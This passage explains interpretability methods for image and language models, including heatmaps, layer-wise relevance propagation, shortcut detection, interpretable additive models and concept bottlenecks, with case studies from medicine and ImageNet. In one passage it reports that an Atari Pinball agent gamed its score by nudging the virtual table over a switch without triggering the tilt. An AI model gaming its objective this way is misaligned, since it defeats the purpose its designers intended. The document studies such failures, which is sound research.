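Developers with access to a network's weights can use backpropagation to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. These slopes, which together form the gradient, are quick to compute. But Samek and Müller point out that the gradient explains a change in the prediction, not the prediction itself. When a network is almost certain, its output levels off near 1, and the slopes can be close to zero even for the pixels that made it certain.

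Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the slopes along a path. It starts from a baseline input x′, often a black image, and gradually turns it into the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes from the baseline to the original. In practice, the software computes the gradient at perhaps 50 points along this path, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's total change from the baseline.

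To apply this to the X-ray, let m and l be the strengths of the marker and the lesion, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible). The function

f = 0.1 + 0.5m + 0.2l + 0.1ml

gives the four outputs in the table. Along the path, m and l both equal α. The slope for the marker is 0.5 + 0.1α, which averages 0.55, and the slope for the lesion is 0.2 + 0.1α, which averages 0.25. These match the Shapley values because the function is so simple, and for other functions the two methods can disagree.

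The shares always add up to f(x) − f(x′), but they depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel doesn't change along the path and gets a share of zero, even if the network relied on that spot being dark.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) gives a coarser picture and is designed for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map and y the network's score for the class in question. Grad-CAM first averages the slope of y over the Z cells of each map, which measures how much that pattern matters for the class:

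αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the maps, weighted by these averages, and sets negative totals to zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one map has a weight of 0.2 and the value 4 in the marker's cell, while another has a weight of 0.1 and the value 3 in the lesion's cell. The heatmap is then 0.8 at the marker and 0.3 at the lesion. For a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last feature maps of ResNet-50 have only 7 by 7 cells, so Grad-CAM can highlight the corner of a scan but often can't separate a marker from whatever is next to it.

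### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output score and passes it backwards through the layers until it reaches the pixels. Each unit divides the relevance it has received among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) · Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i in the layer below contributed to it, typically i's activation times the weight between them. Since each unit passes on exactly what it received, the total stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevances of all the input features add up to the output:

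Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, the marker and the lesion, both equal to 1. Hidden unit A receives 3 from the marker and 1 from the lesion, so its activation is 4. Hidden unit B receives 1 from each, so its activation is 2. The output is 2A + B = 10, of which A contributed 8 and B contributed 2. Working backwards, we split A's relevance of 8 three to one, which gives 6 to the marker and 2 to the lesion. We split B's relevance of 2 evenly. The marker ends up with 7 and the lesion with 3, which add up to the output of 10.

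The sum rule doesn't guarantee that the shares are right, because different sets of shares can add up to the same total. Researchers have proposed several versions of the propagation rule, and some favour positive contributions over negative ones. Different versions can produce different heatmaps for the same prediction.

| Method | Access it needs | Cost of one explanation | What the shares add up to |
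|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs only | Many runs of the network | No exact total |
| SHAP | Outputs only, in its general form | 2ⁿ runs if exact, fewer with sampling | Output minus output with all features removed |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Tens or hundreds of runs | Output minus output for the baseline |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and feature maps | One forward and one backward pass | No exact total |
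| LRP | Weights and activations | One forward and one backward pass | Output |

### Horses, pinball and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to compare two image classifiers that both scored very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher-vector model, an older technique that classifies an image from statistics of its small regions. LRP can be adapted to Fisher-vector models too.

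On some pictures of horses, the network's heatmap showed the highest relevance on the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector model's showed it in the lower left corner, where a line of text gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a source tag, and people had used the data set for years without noticing.

The researchers then tested the heatmap's explanation by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher-vector model's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector model's classification changed from "car" to "horse". Pfungst did the same kind of check when he gave Hans the cue on purpose. Such a check is better evidence than the heatmap alone, but without the heatmap nobody would have known to edit that corner. Samek and Müller add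 that the Fisher-vector model recognised boats by the water around them and trains by the rails.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined networks trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games. One of them scored better than people at Pinball. After long training, its heatmaps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers, the levers that hit the ball. The researchers looked at the games and found that the agent moved the ball close to a switch and then repeatedly nudged the virtual table, which rolled the ball back and forth over the switch and kept scoring. A real pinball machine would register a tilt after a few strong movements and end the turn, but the agent's nudges did not trigger the tilt in the software.

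The pinball agent was maximising its training objective, the score, so its strategy was unintended only in the sense that people expect pinball players to use the flippers. Someone watching the games could have noticed it without a heatmap. In Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, the agent learned to dig a tunnel through the bricks, as good human players do. The heatmaps showed relevance on the ball early in training, and later also on the paddle. Finally, the relevance moved to the corners of the screen, where the agent dug the tunnel.

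Checking heatmaps one at a time takes a lot of expert work. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person only has to look at a few examples from each group. It has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image in a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to those most similar to it, and apply spectral clustering to the resulting graph.
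4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups, and show these groups to a person.

The eigenvalues are those of the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, where A contains the similarities between heatmaps and D is a diagonal matrix of each heatmap's total similarity to the others. If the heatmaps fall into k groups with no links between them, exactly k eigenvalues are zero. If the groups are weakly linked, k eigenvalues are close to zero and the next one is clearly larger. Practical versions rescale this matrix, but the principle is the same.

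SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher-vector model's horse pictures. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other things that accompany riding. In the other two, it was on the source tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of other pictures. In photographs of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky next to it, and the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this shortcut. Their oversight is a good argument for automatic sorting, but it also means that experts can overlook a bad cue even in accurate heatmaps.

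Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They scored each class by how cleanly its heatmaps separate into groups, so that people could start with the most suspicious classes. This led them to a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks and to mannequin heads in pictures of stoles. Among the 20 highest-scoring classes, the ranking was a good guide to which ones contained a suspicious cue, but a low score did not guarantee that a class had none.

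Anders and colleagues tested SpRAy on handwritten digits by adding a colour cue to the training data. They trained ten networks, one for each digit, colouring 20% of the images of that digit. SpRAy detected most of the networks that had learned to use the colour, but it missed the one trained with coloured 8s, which often mistook other coloured digits for 8s.

A person also has to judge whether a group of heatmaps reveals a shortcut. For the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups contained good pictures of swimming trunks. Only the third group, whose heatmaps highlighted men's bare torsos, suggested a bad strategy.

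### Shortcuts inherited from foundation models

Developers now often build a classifier on top of a foundation model, a large model that someone else has trained on broad data for many purposes. For each image, the foundation model produces a representation, a long list of numbers, and the developers train a small classifier on these lists. If the representation reflects a misleading cue, every classifier built on it may rely on that cue.

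Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such cues with BiLRP, an extension of LRP. A foundation model has no diagnosis to explain, so BiLRP explains why it represents two images as similar. The similarity of images x and x′ is the dot product of their representations:

y = Σₖ Φₖ(x) · Φₖ(x′)

BiLRP runs LRP on each number Φₖ for both images and multiplies the results. This assigns a share of the similarity to every pair of features from the two images, such as a patch in the first scan and a patch in the second.

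The main example was PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. The researchers used it to build a detector of COVID-19 from chest X-rays, as hospitals might have done early in the pandemic, when few COVID-19 scans existed. They combined 2,597 scans from the NIH, none showing COVID-19, with 535 scans from a public collection on GitHub, 342 of which showed the disease.

According to the 2024 preprint, the detector had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on scans with COVID-19 and on scans without it. It wrongly flagged 14% of the scans without COVID-19 overall, but 40% of those from GitHub. (The 2025 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* gives different rates.) The test set contained 70 scans without the disease, 45 from the NIH and 25 from GitHub, and all ten or so false positives were GitHub scans. With so few GitHub scans, the true false-positive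 rate for that source could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, but the contrast with the NIH scans is clear.

BiLRP suggested a reason. Much of the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 scans came from text-like annotations in both images, not from the lungs. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes related cues in other networks trained on this collection. Its heatmaps often highlighted arrows and notes that occurred only in the GitHub collection, and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between scans with and without COVID-19. These marks help to distinguish GitHub scans from NIH scans. That was enough for a good overall score because every patient with COVID-19 was in the GitHub collection, but it doesn't help to tell which GitHub patients had COVID-19.

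Splitting the results by source would also have revealed the problem, but BiLRP didn't require knowing where the scans came from. It also worked on the foundation model without reference to a particular diagnosis.

PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP, a widely used model that learns by matching pictures to their captions. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, published by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, traces the reliance on text to CLIP itself. Text in a picture often helps to identify its caption, so training encourages CLIP to use that text.

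The researchers tested this on ordinary photographs. A classifier built on CLIP could tell eight kinds of truck apart with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when they inserted a logo into every picture. They then removed, from an early layer of CLIP, the feature maps that responded most to text. Accuracy was now 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% on those with the logo. This is more direct evidence that the model relied on text than a heatmap would be, because removing the suspected features nearly eliminated the drop in accuracy.

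Another of their examples shows how a heatmap can reassure people too easily. The researchers examined a simple fault detector, not a deep network, that compares a photograph of a factory product with pictures of flawless ones. Pixel heatmaps placed most of the relevance on the actual defects, as an inspector would hope, and a smaller part on the background. The researchers had to divide the relevance by spatial frequency, which separates fine detail from broad shapes, to find that the background part came mostly from very fine detail. A better method of shrinking the photographs smoothed this detail away, and the proportion of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the images before they reached the detector restored most of its performance.

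### A less clear case

A watermark is obviously a bad reason to call an animal a horse, but in medicine it can be harder to decide whether a cue is legitimate. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) report in *Pfungst and Clever Hans* a Clever Hans effect in a collection of brain scans widely used in Alzheimer's research. They trained convolutional networks to distinguish 990 MRI scans of patients from 990 scans of healthy people of similar age and sex.

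Researchers often prepare such scans by skull-stripping, which uses software to erase everything outside the brain. Tinauer and colleagues suspected that this step gives networks an unintended cue, so they trained networks on scans with and without the skull. They also made versions in which each point is either black or white, depending on whether its brightness exceeds a threshold. This removes the fine differences between grey and white matter and leaves only shapes. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over repeated training runs. Accuracy typically varied by four or five points between runs.

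| Version of the scans | With skull | Skull removed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal brightness | 71.1 | 81.6 |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Black and white, medium threshold | 72.7 | 79.6 |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0 | 81.6 |

Once the skull was removed from the scans, removing the grey levels made little difference. Even with the low threshold, which keeps little more than the outline of the brain, the networks were right 78.1% of the time. LRP heatmaps for the skull-stripped scans placed most of the relevance at the edge of the tissue. The researchers conclude that the networks rely mainly on volume and on features that skull-stripping introduces, and that people have overestimated the importance of differences between grey and white matter.

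The accuracies alone don't show what the network trained on normal scans had learned. Each version of the scans had its own networks, so a good score on black-and-white scans shows only that shape is enough to reach that accuracy. The heatmaps link the networks trained on black-and-white scans to the one trained on normal scans, but only moderately. Among the skull-stripped versions, the correlation between their heatmaps was between 0.51 and 0.58.

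It is also unclear whether relying on shape is a mistake. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors use the loss of volume as a sign of it. The artificial edge left by skull-stripping would be a bad cue, but shrinkage also changes the brain's edge, so a heatmap that highlights the edge fits both explanations. The marked pixels of the star were ambiguous in the same way. Running the same scans through a different skull-stripping program would help show how much the network relies on the artificial edge, much as changing the padding did for the aeroplanes. A shortcut would fail on scans from elsewhere, but the study used scans from only one research programme, so it does not establish that this strategy fails there.

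### Removing a cue

When developers have found a bad cue, the simplest remedy is to delete every training image that contains it and train again. Retraining a large network takes a lot of computation, and deleting the images also removes any useful information they contain. Anders and colleagues developed Class Artifact Compensation, which changes the existing network instead. Both variants start with two groups of images, one with the cue and one without, which SpRAy can supply.

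The augmentative variant adds the cue to images of all classes and then trains the network further. If the source tag appears on cars and boats as often as on horses, it no longer helps the network identify horses. Zech and colleagues achieved a similar effect by balancing the pneumonia rates of their two hospitals. Unlike a watermark, a mannequin's head is hard to paste into other pictures, so for such cues Anders and colleagues work with the network's internal activations. They train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the cue from those of images without it, and its weights define a direction v that represents the cue. They then move the activations of other images in that direction during training.

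The projective variant requires no retraining. It inserts a step after one of the network's layers that replaces the activations a with

h(a) = a − v · vᵀ(a − z)

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of images without the cue. This sets the amount of the cue to its normal level and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. For example, if v = (1, 0), z = (1, 4) and an image has activations (3, 5), the result is (1, 5). Anders and colleagues note that this relies on a strong assumption, namely that the network represents everything else at right angles to the cue. If the direction for a hospital's marker overlapped with the direction for lesions, removing the marker would also remove part of the evidence for cancer.

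To test the augmentative variant, they added the cue to every test image. In the coloured-digit experiment, all the original networks had about 99% accuracy on realistic test data, but some fell to about 10% when every digit had the misleading colour. After the correction, all of them did almost as well on the fully coloured test set as on the realistic one.

On ImageNet, pasting the cue into training pictures clearly helped with Chinese characters on pictures of cartons and with the cutting pattern of jigsaw puzzles. It made little difference for the watermark on garbage trucks, which had not affected the network's accuracy much before the correction. Working with internal activations gave larger improvements, but the researchers used the same direction v both to correct the network and to add the cue to the test data. The improvements therefore show that the network had become insensitive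 to that direction, but not that the direction represented the right cue. To check this, the researchers also compared heatmaps from before and after the correction. The comparison showed that for one of four cues, a coloured pattern on pictures of ocarinas (a kind of flute), the direction had not captured the whole cue.

The jigsaw puzzles also show why somebody has to decide what counts as a shortcut. The cutting pattern is arguably what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle, so a network that ignores it has lost a legitimate feature. An i.i.d. test can't settle such questions, because the score can drop whether the network loses a legitimate feature or a shortcut that helped on the test data.

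Pahde et al. (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, applied the same approach to newer networks, including vision transformers, a type of image network that has become common since the first of these studies. They found misleading cues in four medical data sets and reduced their influence on the networks. Comparing such corrections with alternatives requires tests with shifted data. The corrections can remove only the cues that someone has found, and SpRAy missed the colour that one of the digit networks used.

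## Using models that can be read directly

An inherently interpretable model needs no post-hoc explanation, because a person can read and check the model itself. Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions such as those on bail, parole and medical treatment should be made with such models.

### Rudin's argument

If an explanation matched the original model in every case, it would be a readable model that does the same job, and nobody would need the original. If it matches only some of the time, people don't know when to believe it. In Rudin's example, an explanation agrees with the original model in 90% of cases, but someone deciding a single case can't tell whether it belongs to the other 10%.

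An explanation that reproduces a model's outputs may still get the reasons wrong. US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary program, to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that doesn't.

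Rudin's argument works best against explanations that are meant to replace the whole model. The Shapley values in the X-ray example correctly describe one prediction, but they could not replace the network. Even an explanation that may be unfaithful can suggest what to test, as the heatmaps of horse pictures did. Rudin herself writes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed that the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had picked up a scanner label. Her argument is therefore stronger against relying on an explanation in an individual case than against using explanations to look for faults.

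As an alternative to COMPAS, Rudin presents a complete model in four lines:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

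(share of training cases misclassified) + λ · (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, for example, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin reports that on data from Broward County, Florida, the list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain a mistake. A judge can also see at once that the list ignores how serious the current crime is. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores this too, which many judges may not know.

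However, COMPAS is a model that experts designed by hand, not a deep network. Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. The comparison shows that a tiny model can match a long, secret one, but other evidence is needed to argue against deep networks.

### Asthma and pneumonia

A generalised additive model (GAM) can express much more than a short list of rules. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

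g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

In a model that predicts deaths, E[y] is a patient's probability p of dying. The link function g usually converts p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ can be any curve that fits the data, and its graph shows everything the model does with feature j. *FlagGAM* (2026) lists several modern versions of this model, including neural additive models, in which a separate neural network learns each curve.

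Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained such a model to predict deaths from pneumonia. They also included terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for ten pairs of features, viewable as heat maps, and called the result a GA²M. In this model, age contributes about −0.25 for patients under 50 and about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over. If the baseline is −2.1 and the other terms are zero, the risk of death is 8.7% for a 40-year-old and 14.8% for a 90-year-old. If asthma contributed −0.3, the risk for a 90-year-old with asthma would be 11.4%.

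The real model did contain a negative term for asthma, and the researchers knew the pattern from an earlier project. In the mid-1990s, that project compared ways of predicting pneumonia deaths, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a GAM whose curves are all straight lines. But another program in the comparison produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

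The rule matched the data. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admissions would have sent these patients home without the intensive care that had helped lower their death rate.

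An i.i.d. test could not have revealed this fault. Asthma was associated with survival in the test data too, so the rule improved the score. The association would have failed only when the hospital started using the model and changed the patients' treatment. Collecting better data by withholding intensive care from asthma patients would be unethical.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without the asthma feature, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower AUC.

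The GA²M later showed that their worry was reasonable. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. The rule-learning program had missed the chest pain pattern. The AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* suggests that the old networks had learned it without anyone noticing, but nobody has examined them to confirm this.

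In a GA²M, an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw its curve without changing the other terms, but someone still has to judge which terms are wrong. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unedited model works well for health insurers, who presumably want to predict deaths under existing care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

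### Accuracy on tables

Caruana and colleagues compared their models with random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. They used the pneumonia data and a much larger dataset for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC.

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
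| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The readable models performed almost as well as the less readable ones here. The table includes no neural network, but neural networks in the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia patients, only slightly more than the GA²M did.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables with meaningful columns. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants were to build a black box and explain it. Readable models performed just as well as black boxes, and one of them won a prize. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the Explainable Boosting Machine, a modern GAM from Microsoft Research, as about as accurate as leading tree-based black boxes. Readable models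 can even perform better if they help people find errors in the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while correcting the data improved it significantly.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. A finite data set usually allows many different models with nearly the best accuracy, which is also the starting point of the argument against trusting test scores. If this set of models, known as the Rashomon set, is large, it probably includes a readable one. But a large set could still consist entirely of unreadable models, and Rudin presents her argument as a theory that still needs support.

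*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that readable models cannot adequately capture many interesting real-world problems. It cites the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if opaque. The asthma case complicates that view, because the model that best predicts outcomes in old records may not produce the best outcomes when doctors act on it.

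Another objection is that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition, as *No silver bullet* points out. Rudin agrees that the meaning depends on the field. A doctor could go through the pneumonia model's 56 terms in an afternoon, but the readmission data have thousands of features. A doctor could look up any single term in a model built on those data, but would struggle to understand the whole model.

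Rudin concedes that readable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that companies can earn less from a model anyone can copy. She therefore suggests a legal rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

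### Prototypes and concepts for images

A GAM is no use for photographs, because a reader would learn nothing from 50,000 curves, one for each pixel. Researchers instead try to make a network base its output on the concepts people use to discuss pictures.

A prototype network has an extra layer that stores parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, as prototypes. The network measures how closely parts of a new image resemble each prototype, and the score for a class is the weighted sum of these similarities. If a bird's head has a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 2, and its throat has a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 1, the class scores 2.3. Rudin reports that such networks are harder to train but about as accurate as the networks they came from. The model does compute its scores this way, but ordinary network layers still calculate the similarities, so a reader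 can see that two heads matched but not whether they matched in colour or in shape.

Concept bottleneck models use named concepts instead. As Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) explains in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a concept encoder g first estimates whether each concept, such as "black wings", is present in the image x. A label predictor f then works out the answer, such as the bird's species, from the concepts:

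ŷ = f(g(x))

Training penalises errors in both the concepts and the final answer, so it requires images with labels for both. A user can correct a concept. For example, a radiologist who sees bone spurs on an X-ray can set that concept to "present", and the model recalculates its answer.

Concepts that people choose in advance may not be sufficient for the task, or the images may not show them. For skin lesions, language models have proposed "warm to the touch". De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, therefore take the concepts from a network that has already learned the task. MIT News presented their technique as a way to make any computer vision model explain its predictions. It has four steps:

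1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations. This is a small network that reconstructs the activations from a list of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each unit responds to one concept.
2. For each unit, show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and ask for a name.
3. Have GPT-4.1 mark up to about 1,000 images per concept as containing the concept or not.
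4. Train a concept layer on these labels, using the original network's features as input, and then train a linear classifier that predicts the answer from the concepts.

The researchers controlled the average number of concepts needed to account for 95% of the contributions to a class's score. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the original network, the new model at five concepts, and the new model averaged over six settings from five to thirty concepts.

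| Data set | Original network | Five concepts | Average, five to thirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 76.67 | 73.70 | 74.18 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2018) | 79.37 | 72.75 | 75.51 |
| ImageNet | 76.15 | 72.18 | 73.64 |

At five concepts, the readable model loses 3.0 points on birds, 4.0 on ImageNet and 6.6 on skin lesions. The best of the earlier methods that De Santis and colleagues tested lost between 7.5 and 15 points. Rudin's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is a myth therefore has less support for images than for tables. But the readable model's mistakes are easier to trace. It misdiagnosed one lesion as basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

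### Leakage

In a strict concept bottleneck, the answer depends only on the concept layer, but the numbers in that layer may carry more information than their names suggest. Suppose the encoder gives "black wings" a probability of 0.91 for one species and 0.93 for another. Both values mean yes, yet the label predictor can use the difference to tell the two species apart. Researchers call this leakage. In terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, a concept leaks information about the answer Y if

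I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the model's representation of the concept and C is its true value. A concept can also leak information about other concepts.

The clearest evidence of leakage comes from replacing the concepts with random words. De Santis and colleagues did this with an earlier method that labels each concept only on images of the classes assigned to it. On the bird data, the method still came close to the original network's accuracy while using fewer than two "concepts" per decision. Learning such a concept is almost the same as learning the class. Leakage can also occur because the concept layer has many units. If it has as many units as the network has features, a linear classifier can often reconstruct the features from the units, whatever their names are.

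The new method also has leakage. Its real concepts do better than random words when decisions use three to five concepts, but the two do about equally well with about ten or more. The averages in the table above therefore partly reflect leakage, and the five-concept figures give a fairer estimate of how much performance is lost by making the model readable.

One remedy for leakage is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it on. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such "hard" models and warns that richer concept representations, which improve accuracy, tend to leak more. Measuring leakage doesn't show whether a model uses its concepts. Of the four designs in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the one with almost no leakage predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

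Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model without the concept "scales", for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles unless the information gets through in some other way. On this view, leakage is harmless if correcting the concepts still improves the answers, and developers can train models to have this property. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may also help models learn shortcuts, but sets this aside as a problem of deep networks in general. Shortcuts are the main problem for someone deciding whether to trust the output, because a hospital's marker could influence a diagnosis through a concept called "lung opacity" and the list of concepts would still look fine.

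Even without leakage in the label predictor, the encoder may detect a concept by a misleading cue, because it is itself a deep network. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge there is still no systematic way to check for this. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) has a language model discard concepts that look like shortcuts, such as backgrounds, but this can only remove a cue that is named as a separate concept.

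### Language models

The closest equivalent for language is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Its developer calls it the first inherently interpretable language model in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026). Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how the company trained it. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a program that labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with them. Then they inserted a concept layer just before the model's final step. The score of each possible token is a sum:

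score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The unnamed concepts capture information that the library lacks, and the residual holds the rest. Users can see how much each named concept added to a token's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability on performance, because the other models had more training. A better test is the company's smaller training runs with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of computation. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also relied more on concepts and less on the residual. Guide Labs produced these results itself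 and defined the measures of interpretability.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys other designs, including some that need no concept labels. Codebook features, for instance, force a model to build its internal activations from a few entries in a learned list. The entries are often meaningful, but people have to work out what each one stands for.

Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to models with only light constraints on their form, and Steerling-8B is much closer to the lightly constrained end than a GAM is. The sum at Steerling-8B's final step is exact, but most of its 8 billion weights are in the layers that determine which concepts are present, and nobody can read those layers.

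## Relying on testing instead of explanation

People who use Steerling-8B can read its final sum, but must take most of the computation behind it on trust. Some philosophers and medical researchers think this matters less than it seems. They argue that confidence in a network should rest on evidence that it gives the right answers in the conditions where people use it, much as confidence in a drug rests on trials. Their case depends on better tests than the i.i.d. score, which they don't defend on its own.

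### Medicine that works before anyone knows why

The philosopher Alex John London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. The evidence that such drugs work is stronger than any theory of how they work. Doctors' judgement can also be opaque. When a patient differs from those in the trials, it may be unclear what information a doctor used or whether an equally qualified colleague would agree.

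Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed this was false. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice" in fields where causes are as poorly understood as they are in medicine.

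London also draws a different lesson from the asthma case than Caruana does. He thinks the danger came from using the model for a decision that nobody had validated it for, not from the model itself. He proposes approving each model for specific uses, as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions. This would have prevented the mistake if someone had realised that records of treated patients cannot validate a decision about treatment. The researchers in the 1990s realised this because a readable rule about asthma looked wrong to them.

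The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) objects to treating interpretability as a goal in itself. People usually want it for another purpose, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination, and she argues that they should start from that purpose and consider every way of achieving it. For example, a regulator can compare a lending model's decisions for two groups to check whether it treats them differently, without interpreting the model.

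Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) explain why testing can be enough with a theory they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people can know that there is a tree in front of them without knowing how vision works. Evidence that an algorithm is reliable comes from validating its results, checking that they hold up when conditions vary, the track record of similar methods, and expert knowledge. Jacovi and Miller call trust based on such evidence extrinsic trust. Durán and Jongsma add that even when an output is reliable, what a doctor should do also depends on ethical considerations.

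Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current explanation methods can reassure a doctor about an individual patient. A heatmap may mark part of a lung, but the doctor still has to guess which feature of that part the network used. They recommend thorough validation instead, and see explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a related argument by Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues that when a simple function approximates a black box, the black box still makes the decisions. Rudin made the same observation and concluded that people should use readable models.

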